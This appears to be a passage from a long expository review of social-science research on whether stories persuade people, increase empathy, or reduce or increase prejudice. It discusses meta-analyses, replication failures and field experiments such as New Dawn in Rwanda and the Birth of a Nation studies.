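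The choice of characters may also have mattered. In the first experiment, people less inclined to believe in conspiracies tended to identify with Scully, the sceptic, so they could follow the plot without adopting Mulder's view. The audience also agreed with the claims to some extent before watching, and may have learned nothing new from the episode. Nera and colleagues did not vary any of these features, so these explanations are guesses.

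### Missing results

Nera and colleagues published their null result, but other researchers may not have published theirs. Suppose the true effect of a story is 0.1. An experiment with 50 people in each group will be statistically significant only if it finds an effect of about 0.39 or more, while one with 800 in each group needs only about 0.10. If journals published only significant results, the small experiments in print would therefore report much larger effects than the large ones.

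Rahmani and colleagues looked for this pattern in all 377 findings and did not find it. The line relating effect size to the standard error, their measure of imprecision, was almost flat, with a slope of −0.004 (the slope's own standard error was 0.019). They had also searched for unpublished theses. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest form of publication bias, in which small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished.

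A flat line could also result from two patterns that cancel out. Field experiments that assign whole villages to a film can be imprecise even with thousands of participants, and they tend to find small effects. Their results could hide a surplus of large effects among small laboratory experiments. Testing the two groups separately would be more informative, but it would not show how researchers had picked their stories. If they mostly chose stories they expected to work, the average will overstate the effect of a typical story.

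Doré and colleagues ran a similar test on the health trials and found a lopsided distribution. But more trials fell below the average than above it, which is not what one would expect if weak results were missing. Their average depends more on whether a single study is included. They excluded a trial by Bekalu and colleagues as a statistical outlier and got an effect of 0.28. With the trial included, the effect is 0.15 and no longer significant. Rahmani and colleagues cite Bekalu's team for finding a story less persuasive than plain information, so the exclusion may have removed important evidence. By the same rule, Doré and colleagues also removed an outlier from their estimate for intentions, which lowered it from 0.30 to 0.17.

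### Stories compared with arguments

The 14 direct comparisons do not settle whether stories persuade better than arguments. The best estimate of stories' advantage is 0.231, but the interval runs from slightly worse than arguments to far better. The estimate is also hard to take literally, because stories beat no message by 0.236, which would mean that arguments have almost no effect.

Several other meta-analyses find a small advantage for stories. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 health studies and found a correlation of .063, or a d of about 0.13, close to Oschatz and Marker's 0.14. Both are well inside the interval that Rahmani and colleagues report, so the results do not conflict.

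The samples differ, however. Shen and colleagues included printed stories, which had no significant effect, while audio and video stories did have one. Oschatz and Marker used only experiments with a single exposure and a later follow-up, nearly all of them about health. They also had 14 experiments, but their interval is much narrower (0.05 to 0.24). Their statistical method may partly explain this, since some methodologists recommend a different one for fewer than 25 studies.

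It is also unclear whether stories change attitudes more than other messages do. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had an immediate advantage of 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but almost none for beliefs. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more, while narratives changed intentions more. A newer meta-analysis of environmental messages by Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, also found that narratives raised intentions, and that the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on the conditions. These last two papers compare kinds of evidence, such as one patient's case and a percentage, which is different from comparing a story with a leaflet full of reasons.

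An average advantage may not much help someone choose between a story and an argument. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the data of Shen and colleagues and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar future study is likely to fall. It runs from about 0.2 standard deviations in favour of the argument to about 0.5 in favour of the story. They point out that both messages may work well even when the difference between them is small.

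*Narratives or not?* reports an experiment with 593 people on vaccinating children against human papillomavirus (HPV), in which non-narrative messages raised intentions more than stories did among those who were not yet ready to act. This result does not fit well with the idea that stories work by lowering resistance, because unready parents should be the ones with resistance to lower.

Outside experiments, people often put stories into their arguments. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, describe two earlier analyses of the forum, which found little connection between telling a story and earning this mark. But the people replying chose whether to tell a story. If they did so mainly when they lacked good arguments, the analyses could have missed a real benefit.

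Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract more people. Participants in several experiments, including some on screening for cervical or breast cancer, enjoyed the story more than equivalent information without a story. But none of the experiments comparing the two formats let people decline to watch, so they could not show whether more people would choose the story.

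The difference could be large. In the hypothetical refugee experiment, the leaflet raised readers' ratings by 4 points and Samira's story raised them by 6. Suppose the charity offers each to 1,000 people, and 100 read the leaflet while 300 read the story. Averaged over everyone offered it, the leaflet raises ratings by 0.4 points and the story by 1.8. If only 100 people had read the story, it would have raised the average by 0.6 points.

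This calculation assumes that the story attracts people who don't already agree with it. In both *X-Files* experiments, the people most inclined to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode most, and in the second this was apparently because they found it more plausible and coherent. A film about Samira might likewise attract mostly people who already wanted to admit more refugees.

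## Whether fiction increases empathy

Most experiments on stories measure opinions about the story's own subject. Many people make the broader claim that reading fiction makes people more empathic in general. If they are right, Samira's story might make a reader more patient with a difficult neighbour as well as kinder to refugees.

### Three meanings of empathy

The claim that fiction increases empathy can mean three things. Readers may feel dread for a character as a guard walks towards her. They may become better at working out what other people think and feel, which psychologists call theory of mind, and so notice that a colleague's cheerfulness is forced. Or they may come to care more about other people's welfare, and still do so a month after finishing the book.

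Understanding people, feeling for them and treating them well can easily occur separately. A good con artist reads people very well but does not care about them, and plenty of people cry at films without treating anyone better the next day. Hardly anyone doubts that stories make us feel for characters. The dispute is about whether stories leave us better at understanding real people, or more concerned about them, after the story ends.

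Researchers usually test the skill with photographs of faces and measure concern with questionnaires. The most common questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, asks people how well statements describe them, for example that they often feel tender towards the less fortunate. One of its four parts asks how deeply they get involved with characters in novels and films. When researchers count that part towards empathy, keen novel readers tend to score higher almost by definition.

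### Kidd and Castano's experiments

The best-known experiments tested theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people think and feel. In *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (*Science*, 2013), Kidd and Castano argued that literary fiction gives readers practice because its characters are hard to understand, so readers have to infer their thoughts and feelings much as they do with real people. Popular fiction has more predictable characters, so it should give less practice. Kidd and Castano had no way to measure how literary a text is, so they relied on prize juries and the canon.

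In their first experiment, 86 people read one of six short texts. Three were literary, including a story by Chekhov, and three were nonfiction, including a magazine article about the potato. The readers then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. For each of 36 photographs showing only the area around a person's eyes, they chose which of four words described the person's state of mind. The options for one photograph are irritated, comforting, bored and playful, and the correct answer is playful. Someone who guessed every time would get about nine right. People who had read literary fiction scored higher than those who had read nonfiction.

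Four more experiments, with 69 to 356 people each, compared literary with popular fiction, and two also had a group that read nothing. Readers of literary fiction scored higher each time on a test of recognising emotions. In the largest experiment, they scored 1.25 points out of 36 higher on the eye test than readers of popular fiction, or roughly a third of a standard deviation.

Transportation does not seem to have been responsible. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading*, an annotated edition of the paper for students, shows that readers in the largest experiment were about equally absorbed in the two kinds of fiction and enjoyed the popular stories more. More absorbed readers also did no better on the test. Any effect literary fiction had on these readers probably came through a different mechanism from the one Green and Brock proposed for beliefs.

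The statistical evidence was weaker than five successes in a row suggest. *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction* (Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2018) examined the p-values from the four comparisons with popular fiction. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. When researchers study a real effect with enough people, most of their significant p-values should be very small. Three of these four were between about .04 and .06, close to the usual cut-off of .05. The paper concluded that the experiments provided little or no evidence for the effect.

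### The replications

Panero and colleagues (2016) combined the work of three independent research groups in *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* They randomly assigned 792 people to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Those who read literary fiction did not score significantly higher on the eye test than those in any other condition.

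Kidd and Castano replied that the replicators had kept people who had obviously not read the texts, that random assignment had failed, and that some participants had not completed a questionnaire used in the analysis. The first complaint is reasonable, because a story cannot affect someone who clicks past it. When Kidd and Castano reanalysed the data with their own exclusions, readers of literary fiction scored significantly higher than readers of popular fiction. But in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves…* (2017), Panero and colleagues pointed out that even this analysis did not reproduce the original pattern. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because the original claim was that readers of literary fiction also score higher than people who read nonfiction or nothing.

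Van Kuijk and colleagues had the same problem with their own data. They repeated the largest of the original experiments with the same six stories, and in their final sample of 393 people, literary fiction led by 1.46 points, slightly more than in the original. They had followed Kidd and Castano's rule of excluding anyone who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. In an earlier Dutch article, the team had analysed the same experiment with somewhat different rules and found no effect. The main change was to exclude anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any single page.

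Someone who spends three minutes on the first page and ten seconds on the second passes the first rule but fails the stricter one. The stricter rule should leave a group of more careful readers, and if literary fiction increases empathy, the effect should be larger in that group. Rolf Zwaan, one of the researchers, wrote in *a replication with wrinkle* (2018) that they could think of no sound theoretical reason for the opposite result. They still counted the experiment as a qualified success because they had set out to copy the original procedure.

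Another reason for caution about this success is that Van Kuijk and colleagues did not assign people to stories at random. They advertised each story as a separate task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and people picked one. The advertisements were identical, so people could not choose by content, but this method is weaker than random assignment.

A large replication project produced a clearer result. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018) reports replications of 21 experiments from those journals, with samples about five times the original size on average and plans that the original authors had reviewed. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) reports that eight of the 21 failed to replicate. Kidd and Castano's was one of them,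 even after the replicators collected a second round of data.

Kidd and Castano also ran three preregistered replications of their own, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. In *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind* (2019), they report that one succeeded and two failed. They call the failures uninformative because the results were too imprecise to rule out an effect that the original experiments could plausibly have detected.

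FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, counts four failures, one mixed result and one success. However, the success and one of the failures come from two analyses of one experiment by the Dutch team. Without that experiment, three failures and one mixed result remain. It seems unlikely that reading one short literary text reliably improves people's ability to infer what others think and feel by as much as a third of a standard deviation.

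### Averages across experiments and across lifetimes

A smaller effect is still possible. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir's 2018 meta-analysis of experiments on fiction and social cognition found an average benefit of 0.15 to 0.16 standard deviations (reported in Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues, *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, 2023). On the eye test, this would be about two-thirds of a point. Van Kuijk and colleagues pooled only the experiments that compared literary with popular fiction on that test and found an average effect of 0.79 points (95% interval −0.06 to 1.66). They describe this as small and non-significant, but it is about the same size as the effect in the larger meta-analysis. The interval is wide because there were few experiments and their results varied.

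*Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (2024), a preregistered meta-analysis by Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, also found a small average benefit, about 0.14, across a wider range of mental abilities. None of these averages is very secure. Dodell-Feder and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis of p-values from experimental studies that found signs of a real effect, but the result became inconclusive when single studies were left out.

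Average effect sizes are somewhat larger for lifetime reading. Researchers measure it with the Author Recognition Test, in which people tick the names of real authors on a list that also contains invented names. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Micah Mumper and Richard Gerrig found that people who had read more fiction were better at inferring what others think and feel. The correlation was about .2, so lifetime reading accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in this ability. Correlations with empathy questionnaires were smaller.

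The experiments can show that reading caused a difference, but most involve a single short text. The lifetime studies cover years of reading, but because they are correlational, they cannot show whether reading improved empathy. People who are good at understanding others may enjoy novels more. Vocabulary could also explain much of the correlation, because the eye test depends heavily on knowing the words, and people who read a lot know more words. Panero and colleagues found that lifetime reading predicted scores on the eye test even though the assigned story made no difference, and they mention verbal ability as a possible reason.

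Dodell-Feder and colleagues gave everyone a dictionary of the answer words for the eye test and found a correlation of only .14 between lifetime reading and scores on the test. Lifetime reading was unrelated to a broader measure of mind-reading that combined the eye test with three other scores, so the link may be partly specific to the eye test.

### Longer reading and absorbed readers

If fiction increases empathy through practice, a longer course of reading should do more than one story. Dodell-Feder and colleagues tested this by asking young adults to read fiction, read nonfiction, or not read for pleasure at all for four weeks. The two reading groups were asked to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week. The fiction was classic short stories and novellas. The nonfiction covered subjects such as astronomy and excluded biography and memoir, so it contained very little about people.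 According to their own daily reports, the readers kept closely to the schedule.

The 210 people with complete results then took tests of mind-reading, empathy and social life, including loneliness and the size of their social networks. Fiction readers did no better than either other group on any of the three. The only significant difference was that nonfiction readers scored higher on empathy than people who had not read. Reading about astronomy seems unlikely to increase empathy, and with nine comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

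With about 70 people in each group, though, the trial only had a good chance of detecting effects of around half a standard deviation or more. Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations as reliably would take about 700 people per group. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit from a month of reading, but not against a small one. The participants also took the tests some days after they last read, so any short-lived boost would have faded by then.

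*The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition* describes two experiments with a better comparison, because one group read true stories about people. The first, a preregistered experiment with 340 participants, found no differences between readers of fiction, true stories and expository nonfiction after a short reading. In the second, 104 people read a whole book over seven days, and the groups again changed no differently from one another.

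Fiction may increase empathy only in readers who are absorbed in the story. Matthijs Bal and Martijn Veltkamp tested this in *How does fiction reading influence empathy?* (2013), with two experiments on Dutch students, 66 in the first and 97 in the second. Some students read fiction and the rest read newspaper articles. The fiction was a Sherlock Holmes story in one experiment and part of José Saramago's novel *Blindness* in the other. The students rated their own empathy before reading, right after and a week later. In the first experiment, highly transported fiction readers rated themselves as more empathic after a week. In both experiments, fiction readers who were hardly transported rated themselves as less empathic.

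A delayed gain in empathy is plausible. Green and Appel describe how people keep thinking about a story after it ends, for example by imagining another ending, and this could give empathy time to develop. But Bal and Veltkamp randomly assigned only what students read, not how absorbed they became, and only the first of their two small experiments found a gain. They also relied on students' descriptions of themselves, which may not match how the students treat other people.

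The four-week trial also tested this, because its readers rated their absorption every week on a version of the Transportation Scale. Their absorption was unrelated to their mind-reading, empathy or social life, and absorbed fiction readers did not gain more than absorbed nonfiction readers. The trial could have missed a modest relationship, but the evidence for a special benefit to absorbed readers still comes mainly from one experiment with 66 students.

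### Empathy and fairness

Even if fiction makes people more empathic, it would not necessarily improve their moral judgments, because empathy favours whoever they are attending to. The psychologist Paul Bloom makes this argument in *Against Empathy* (2016), where he compares empathy to a spotlight that shows one person's suffering vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark.

The standard evidence comes from *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), by Daniel Batson, Tricia Klein and colleagues. Students listened to what they believed was an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list for a treatment that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. The researchers asked some students to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them could then move her off the waiting list to get help immediately,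 but children with a stronger claim would have to wait longer. About a third of the objective listeners chose to move her, compared with about three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

In a companion experiment, people who had favoured someone out of empathy agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair. Their empathy had changed their behaviour but not their view of what was right. An absorbing story encourages the same kind of attention as Batson's instructions. If readers of Samira's story had to decide which families should leave the camp first, many would probably choose hers, even if they knew that four hundred others had been there longer.

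Defenders of empathy reply that people are not impartial to begin with. Someone who has never thought about refugees usually gives their interests no weight. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argues that eighteenth-century novels taught readers to recognise that people of another class or sex had inner lives like their own, and that this helped make equal rights seem self-evident. One of her examples is Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, whose heroine is a servant. Her evidence is historical, so it is hard to separate the effect of the novels from that of other changes at the time. Batson's own later experiments support part of the reply, since empathy for one member of a stigmatised group sometimes improved attitudes to the whole group.

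The philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes a more qualified position in *Poetic Justice* (1995). She thinks novels help judges and citizens understand what a decision means for the people it affects, but she wants this understanding to supplement rules and impartial reasoning. On her view, Batson's students lacked such rules and reasoning. They had also heard from only one child, Sheri, and might have chosen differently after hearing interviews with some of the children ahead of her.

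Both sides can accept Batson's result. They disagree about whether empathy more often leads people to help those they had neglected or to favour one person unfairly over others, and the answer probably depends on whose story people hear. A novel about Samira could make readers fairer if they had ignored refugees before. If they were already choosing between refugee families, it could make them less fair, unless it also followed a family that had waited longer.

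## Stories, prejudice and social norms

Researchers distinguish a private attitude from a perceived social norm, which is what a person believes others do or approve of. A reader of Samira's story may come to think better of refugees and still say nothing when her brother-in-law calls them scroungers over dinner, because she expects the rest of the family to agree with him. Someone else may dislike refugees but keep it to himself because nobody he knows talks that way any more. A story could change the attitude or the perceived norm, and it could also change what people are willing to say or do.

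### Beliefs and norms in Rwanda

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi minority. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera called *New Dawn* to promote reconciliation. The programme could not mention ethnicity directly, so it told the story of two fictional communities that quarrel over land and government favours until one attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. Wiser characters explain how violence builds up and how people recover from trauma.

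In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested the programme on 480 adults in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Every month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes on a portable stereo to a group of about 40 people in each community. Listeners cried out when a character was beaten and shouted encouragement to the lovers.

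At the end of the year, the listeners' beliefs had not moved towards the programme's messages. They were no more likely than the control group to think that violence builds gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to think that people can recover from trauma, although the programme taught that they can. But their answers differed from the control group's on most of the questions that Paluck classed as social norms. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had roughly a 40 percent chance after a year of *New Dawn*. Listeners also agreed more that people should speak up when they disagree with something.

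Paluck then watched what people did when they thought the research was over. At a farewell party, each community received a stereo and a set of cassettes and had to decide how to share them. Usually someone proposed giving everything to the local authority. Others then made seven dissenting proposals across the six *New Dawn* communities, such as having the group look after the stereo itself, but only one across the six communities that had heard the health programme.

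This is an unusually good measure of behaviour, but it gives only six comparisons, and in two of them the number of dissenting proposals was equal. The distinction between beliefs and norms is also less clear than it looks. Respondents' answers about whether people should "keep quiet" about things they disagree with could easily express their own moral judgment. *New Dawn* had no effect on responses to the statement that most plainly described other people, "There is mistrust in my community". It may be safer to conclude that the programme changed listeners' views of how to behave, but not their beliefs about violence and trauma.

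Paluck suggests that the beliefs did not change because her participants had so much experience of the subject. Sixty-nine percent had lost at least one relative in 1994. The programme taught that mass violence does not come suddenly, but one man said it had fallen on them "like a sudden rain". She cites the experiment by Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis in which students resisted a story's claims when they knew the setting. That result did not replicate, although living through a genocide is a very different kind of familiarity from recognising one's own campus.

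### Reporting violence in Uganda

The film festival in rural Uganda where Wilke and colleagues tested videos about absent teachers also included videos about violence against women. An earlier pilot had portrayed such violence as wrong and illegal but had not changed attitudes. For the festival, Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020) focused on why people who know about a beating stay silent (*Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*).

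Silence was common even though most people disapproved of serious violence. In the control villages, 86 percent said that people should intervene if a man beats his wife every evening, but about 63 percent of women expected to be scolded as gossips if they reported an incident. A woman could therefore think that a violent neighbour should be stopped, believe that the rest of the village agreed, and still have a good reason to keep quiet.

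Each of the three videos lasted between four and a half and eight minutes. In the first two, a neighbour hears a woman's screams but does nothing, and the woman later dies. Her family regret not speaking out. In the third, a woman in another village tells her parents that her husband beats her. They believe her and bring in the local women's representative, and the marriage improves.

Of the 112 villages, 48 were randomly assigned to see these videos, and the 64 control villages saw the same feature films with videos on other subjects or none. In surveys about two and eight months later, interviewers asked people to imagine that a cousin's husband had severely beaten her. The table compares the answers of the 321 women who had attended the festival and completed both surveys with those of women in the control villages.

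| Would involve | Control group at 8 months | Difference at 2 months | Difference at 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cousin's parents | 46% | +10 points | +14 points |
| The women's representative | 58% | +8 points | +17 points |
| The village leader | 22% | +6 points | +6 points |
| The police | 16% | +11 points | +13 points |

The differences for the village leader, and for the women's representative at two months, could be due to chance. Men's average willingness to report rose by only 2 to 4 points. Women became more willing to report to the police even though no police officer appears in the videos, so they had apparently learned something more general than to copy what the characters did.

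The videos did not change views on gender equality or on whether a man has good reason to hit a disobedient wife. Nor did they change the belief that intervening prevents further violence, because most people already held it. But women's expectation of being scolded for gossiping fell by 11 points. A follow-up survey experiment in *Reducing Violence against Women in Uganda through Video Dramas* (Cooper, Green and Wilke, 2020) found signs that the videos had made allegations more credible. A woman who expects people to believe her has less to fear from reporting violence, even if views on hitting a disobedient wife stay the same.

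Violence itself may also have fallen. Eight months after the festival, 21 percent of women in the control villages said a woman in their household had experienced violence in the previous six months. The figure was about 5 points lower where the videos had been shown, which would mean the campaign prevented violence in roughly 300 households (95% interval 52 to 534). It seems unlikely that women had learned to disapprove of violence and under-reported it to please the interviewers, because their stated attitudes had not changed. A campaign for speaking out should also, if anything, make women more willing to tell an interviewer about violence.

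The evidence is fragile. Green and colleagues had not listed this yes-or-no measure in their advance plan. They had listed the number of incidents, but the drop in that number was not statistically significant. Reports from village health volunteers and other villagers showed no effect. The researchers acknowledge that the result could be a fluke. The evidence on willingness to report is much stronger.

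### Watching alone and watching with neighbours

The Rwandan and Ugandan audiences both followed the story in groups, which may have mattered as much as the plot. A woman who watches the video in a hall learns that her neighbours have seen it too, and she can guess that they are aware she knows this. A report of violence will therefore mean much the same to all of them. If she read the same story at home, she would learn nothing about what her neighbours now think.

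In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Eric Arias (2019) tried to separate these effects with an audio drama about violence against women in a rural Mexican community. People who heard it publicly became less accepting of such violence, while people who received a recording to play at home did not. This fits the idea that a story changes norms by becoming common knowledge.

An experiment in Nigeria gave a different result. *MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young people's relationships that also teaches viewers about HIV. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019) randomly assigned about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25, in 80 urban and suburban locations, to watch either *Shuga* or a series without educational content. *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV, and their attitudes to HIV and risky sex improved. Eight months later, they were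 twice as likely as the other group to get tested for HIV, and the women among them had fewer sexually transmitted infections.

Banerjee and colleagues also varied the social messages that viewers of *Shuga* received and the people they watched it with. Neither made a significant difference, so the series seems to have influenced viewers mainly as individuals. Its effects were stronger among viewers who said they were more involved in the story, although these viewers may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

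The two results may differ because the behaviours differ. Someone can take an HIV test without the neighbours finding out, and knowing more about the disease may be reason enough to take one. Reporting a neighbour's husband is public, and the consequences depend on how other people react. If this is right, a story about norms will help most where people already want to act but fear how others will respond. Nobody has yet compared a private and a public behaviour within one experiment of this kind, and the average effect on norms in the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues was too imprecise to show whether this explanation is right.

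### Warmer feelings towards a group

Stories can also change how people feel about a group without changing their behavior. In *Entertainment-education effectively reduces prejudice*, Murrar and Brauer (2018) had 193 White Americans watch six episodes of a sitcom in one session. Half watched *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a comedy about Muslims in a small Canadian town who argue with their parents and fall in love like anyone else. The rest watched *Friends*, whose main characters are all White. To hide the study's purpose, the experimenter said there were 12 possible sitcoms and had each person draw one from an envelope.

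Viewers rated their warmth and liking for Arabs on scales from 0 to 100. The average rose from 64 to 71 among those who watched *Little Mosque* and stayed at 64 among those who watched *Friends*, a final difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap between ratings of Whites and Arabs was 5 points in the *Little Mosque* group and 13 in the *Friends* group (d of about 0.5). *Little Mosque* viewers also showed less bias on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair Arab-Muslim and other names with pleasant or unpleasant words.

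Four to six weeks later, 154 people answered again. The gap between ratings of Whites and Arabs was still 7 points smaller among those who had watched *Little Mosque*. Their ratings of Arabs were still 5 points higher, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

Watching the sitcom *Little Mosque* did not make people more willing to volunteer for an organisation defending Arabs' civil rights or to leave an email address for information about it. Many people who feel warmly towards a group would still not sign up for a campaign on its behalf.

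The results also do not fit a simple account in which absorption causes persuasion. Viewers found *Little Mosque* slightly less absorbing than *Friends* and identified somewhat less with its characters. Within the *Little Mosque* group, the more absorbed viewers rated Arabs more favourably, with a correlation of .33, but viewers who already liked Arabs would probably have found the programme easier to get into.

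In a second experiment, Murrar and Brauer used a four-minute music video with likeable Muslim characters. It reduced prejudice more than imagining a pleasant meeting with a member of the group or reading an article saying that groups can change, two established methods that had no effect here. *Entertainment Education as a Means to Reduce Anti-Muslim Prejudice* reports that the video also reduced prejudice in a study of 203 people in Germany. There, the video seemed to work by lowering anxiety about meeting Muslims and strengthening the belief that groups can change, whereas Murrar and Brauer had credited identification. The evidence that the video reduces prejudice is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it does so.

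### Harry Potter and real minorities

All these stories were about the people whose treatment they were meant to improve. In *The greatest magic of Harry Potter*, Vezzali, Stathi and colleagues (2015) asked whether a fantasy could reduce prejudice against real groups that never appear in it. Some wizards in J. K. Rowling's novels despise people without magical parents, and Harry befriends many of the outcasts. Readers might become more sympathetic to real groups such as immigrants, or only to the fictional outcasts.

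The only experiment in the paper involved 34 Italian primary school children. In six weekly sessions, a researcher read passages to groups of five or six and led a discussion. Some groups heard passages about prejudice, such as the one in which a classmate insults Harry's friend Hermione over her parents. Others heard neutral passages, such as the one in which Harry buys his first wand. A week after the last session, the children who had heard about prejudice had better attitudes to immigrants, but only if they identified with Harry.

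With about 17 children in each condition, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, which is several times the usual effect of a story. A result limited to the children who identified with Harry is even less reliable. A bigger problem is that one group spent six weeks talking with an adult about the harm prejudice does, while the other talked about topics such as their favourite sports. The adult's questions might have had the same effect after a story about anything else.

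The other two studies were surveys. In one, as Relkov (2014) summarises, Italian secondary school students who had read more of the books and identified with Harry had more favourable attitudes towards gay people. In the other, among British university students who did not identify with the villain, Voldemort, those who had read more of the books had better attitudes towards refugees. Vezzali and colleagues controlled for how many of the films people had seen, but tolerant young people may enjoy these novels more and find Voldemort more repellent. Together, the three studies make it plausible, but do not show, that reading the series reduces prejudice.

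### Personal stories on the doorstep

Some of the most careful experiments on prejudice use true personal stories rather than fiction. In *deep canvassing*, campaigners visit voters, ask about their views without judging them, and exchange stories from their own lives. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that a conversation of this kind in South Florida, lasting about ten minutes, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months compared with a similar visit about recycling. They attributed much of the effect to encouraging voters to take another person's perspective.

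*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes Through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven American locations. In the experiment on attitudes toward immigrants without legal status, conversations using only arguments had no effect, but otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. In the other two experiments, on prejudice against transgender people, the effects were about 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

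On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is 2 points. This is much smaller than the sitcom's effect, but the canvassers spoke to ordinary voters who had not volunteered to watch anything, about a subject they had probably argued about before. A lasting shift of 2 points could matter in a close referendum, though producing it takes a trained canvasser a good deal of time.

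The conversations combined several kinds of storytelling. Canvassers might ask voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different (analogic perspective-taking). They might ask about an immigrant the voter knew, which led the voter to tell that person's story (vicarious perspective-giving). Or they might tell the voter about an immigrant's experiences (perspective-getting). *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) tested these strategies separately in further field and survey experiments and found consistent support only for perspective-getting.

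This was surprising because many people had attributed the success in Florida to voters thinking about their own lives. It also makes the canvassing results more comparable to the rest of the research on stories, because readers of Samira's story also learn what happened to a stranger. But a canvasser, unlike a printed page, can listen patiently and without judging, which may make the stranger's story easier to accept.

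### Stories that increase prejudice

A story can also make an audience more hostile by the same routes, sometimes against its makers' wishes. The American sitcom *All in the Family* (1971–1979) was meant to ridicule its bigoted main character, Archie Bunker, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Writing a New Story*, some viewers identified with him and saw nothing wrong with his racial slurs. The best-known evidence is a 1974 survey by Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach, which found that more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie, though a survey cannot show that he made them more prejudiced.

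D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), the first American blockbuster, was racist by design. It depicts Black men, many of them played by White actors in blackface, as a threat to White women, and the Ku Klux Klan as the South's rescuers. For *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* (1933), Ruth Peterson and Louis Thurstone showed the film to 434 pupils in a small Illinois town, few of whom had ever met a Black person. The pupils' attitudes to Black people became much less favourable, and about 60 percent of the change remained five months later.

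Peterson and Thurstone had no control group, so they could not rule out other influences over those months. Such influences are less likely to explain the immediate change, because they took the second measurement soon after the screening. The film changed private attitudes a great deal, but *New Dawn* did not. Pupils who knew Black people only from the screen had nothing to check the film against, whereas Rwandans had their own memories of the violence.

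It would now be unethical to show such a film in randomly chosen towns to test whether it led to lynchings, so the economist Desmond Ang (2023), in *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate*, used the film's original tour instead. Because the film toured as a special event for about five years, it reached different counties at different times. Ang compared each county before and after the film arrived with counties it had not reached at that time. Lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in the month after it arrived.

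Long-standing differences between counties, such as poverty or a history of violence, cannot explain a jump that coincides with a film's arrival. Tension that was already rising in some places could explain it only if distributors sent the film there and timed its arrival to within weeks. Lynchings were rare in any one county, however, so the estimate of a fivefold increase rests on a fairly small number of attacks and is imprecise.

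Timing is less useful for studying slower outcomes, such as the growth of the Klan in the 1920s. A county that welcomed the film might have welcomed the Klan anyway. Ang therefore used the locations of theatres built before the film existed. Counties with a suitable theatre were more likely to get a screening, for reasons unrelated to their views on race. Assuming that theatres affected Klan membership only by attracting the film, Ang concluded from the higher membership in counties with theatres that the film increased support for the Klan.

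Theatres may be linked to Klan growth for reasons other than the film. Towns with theatres also had more shops, railway connections and people who could afford membership fees, all of which could help Klan recruiters. Ang adjusted for differences of this kind, but nobody can be sure that he accounted for them all. Even more caution is needed with his finding that counties where the film was shown still had more hate crimes and hate groups a century later.

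*Reconciliation Narratives* (2023), by Elena Esposito and colleagues, also studied the screenings and found that after the film arrived, local public language became more patriotic and more men enlisted in the army. The researchers argue that the film brought White Northerners and Southerners together by giving them a common enemy, which suggests that a story can make people more generous to one group by making them crueller to another.

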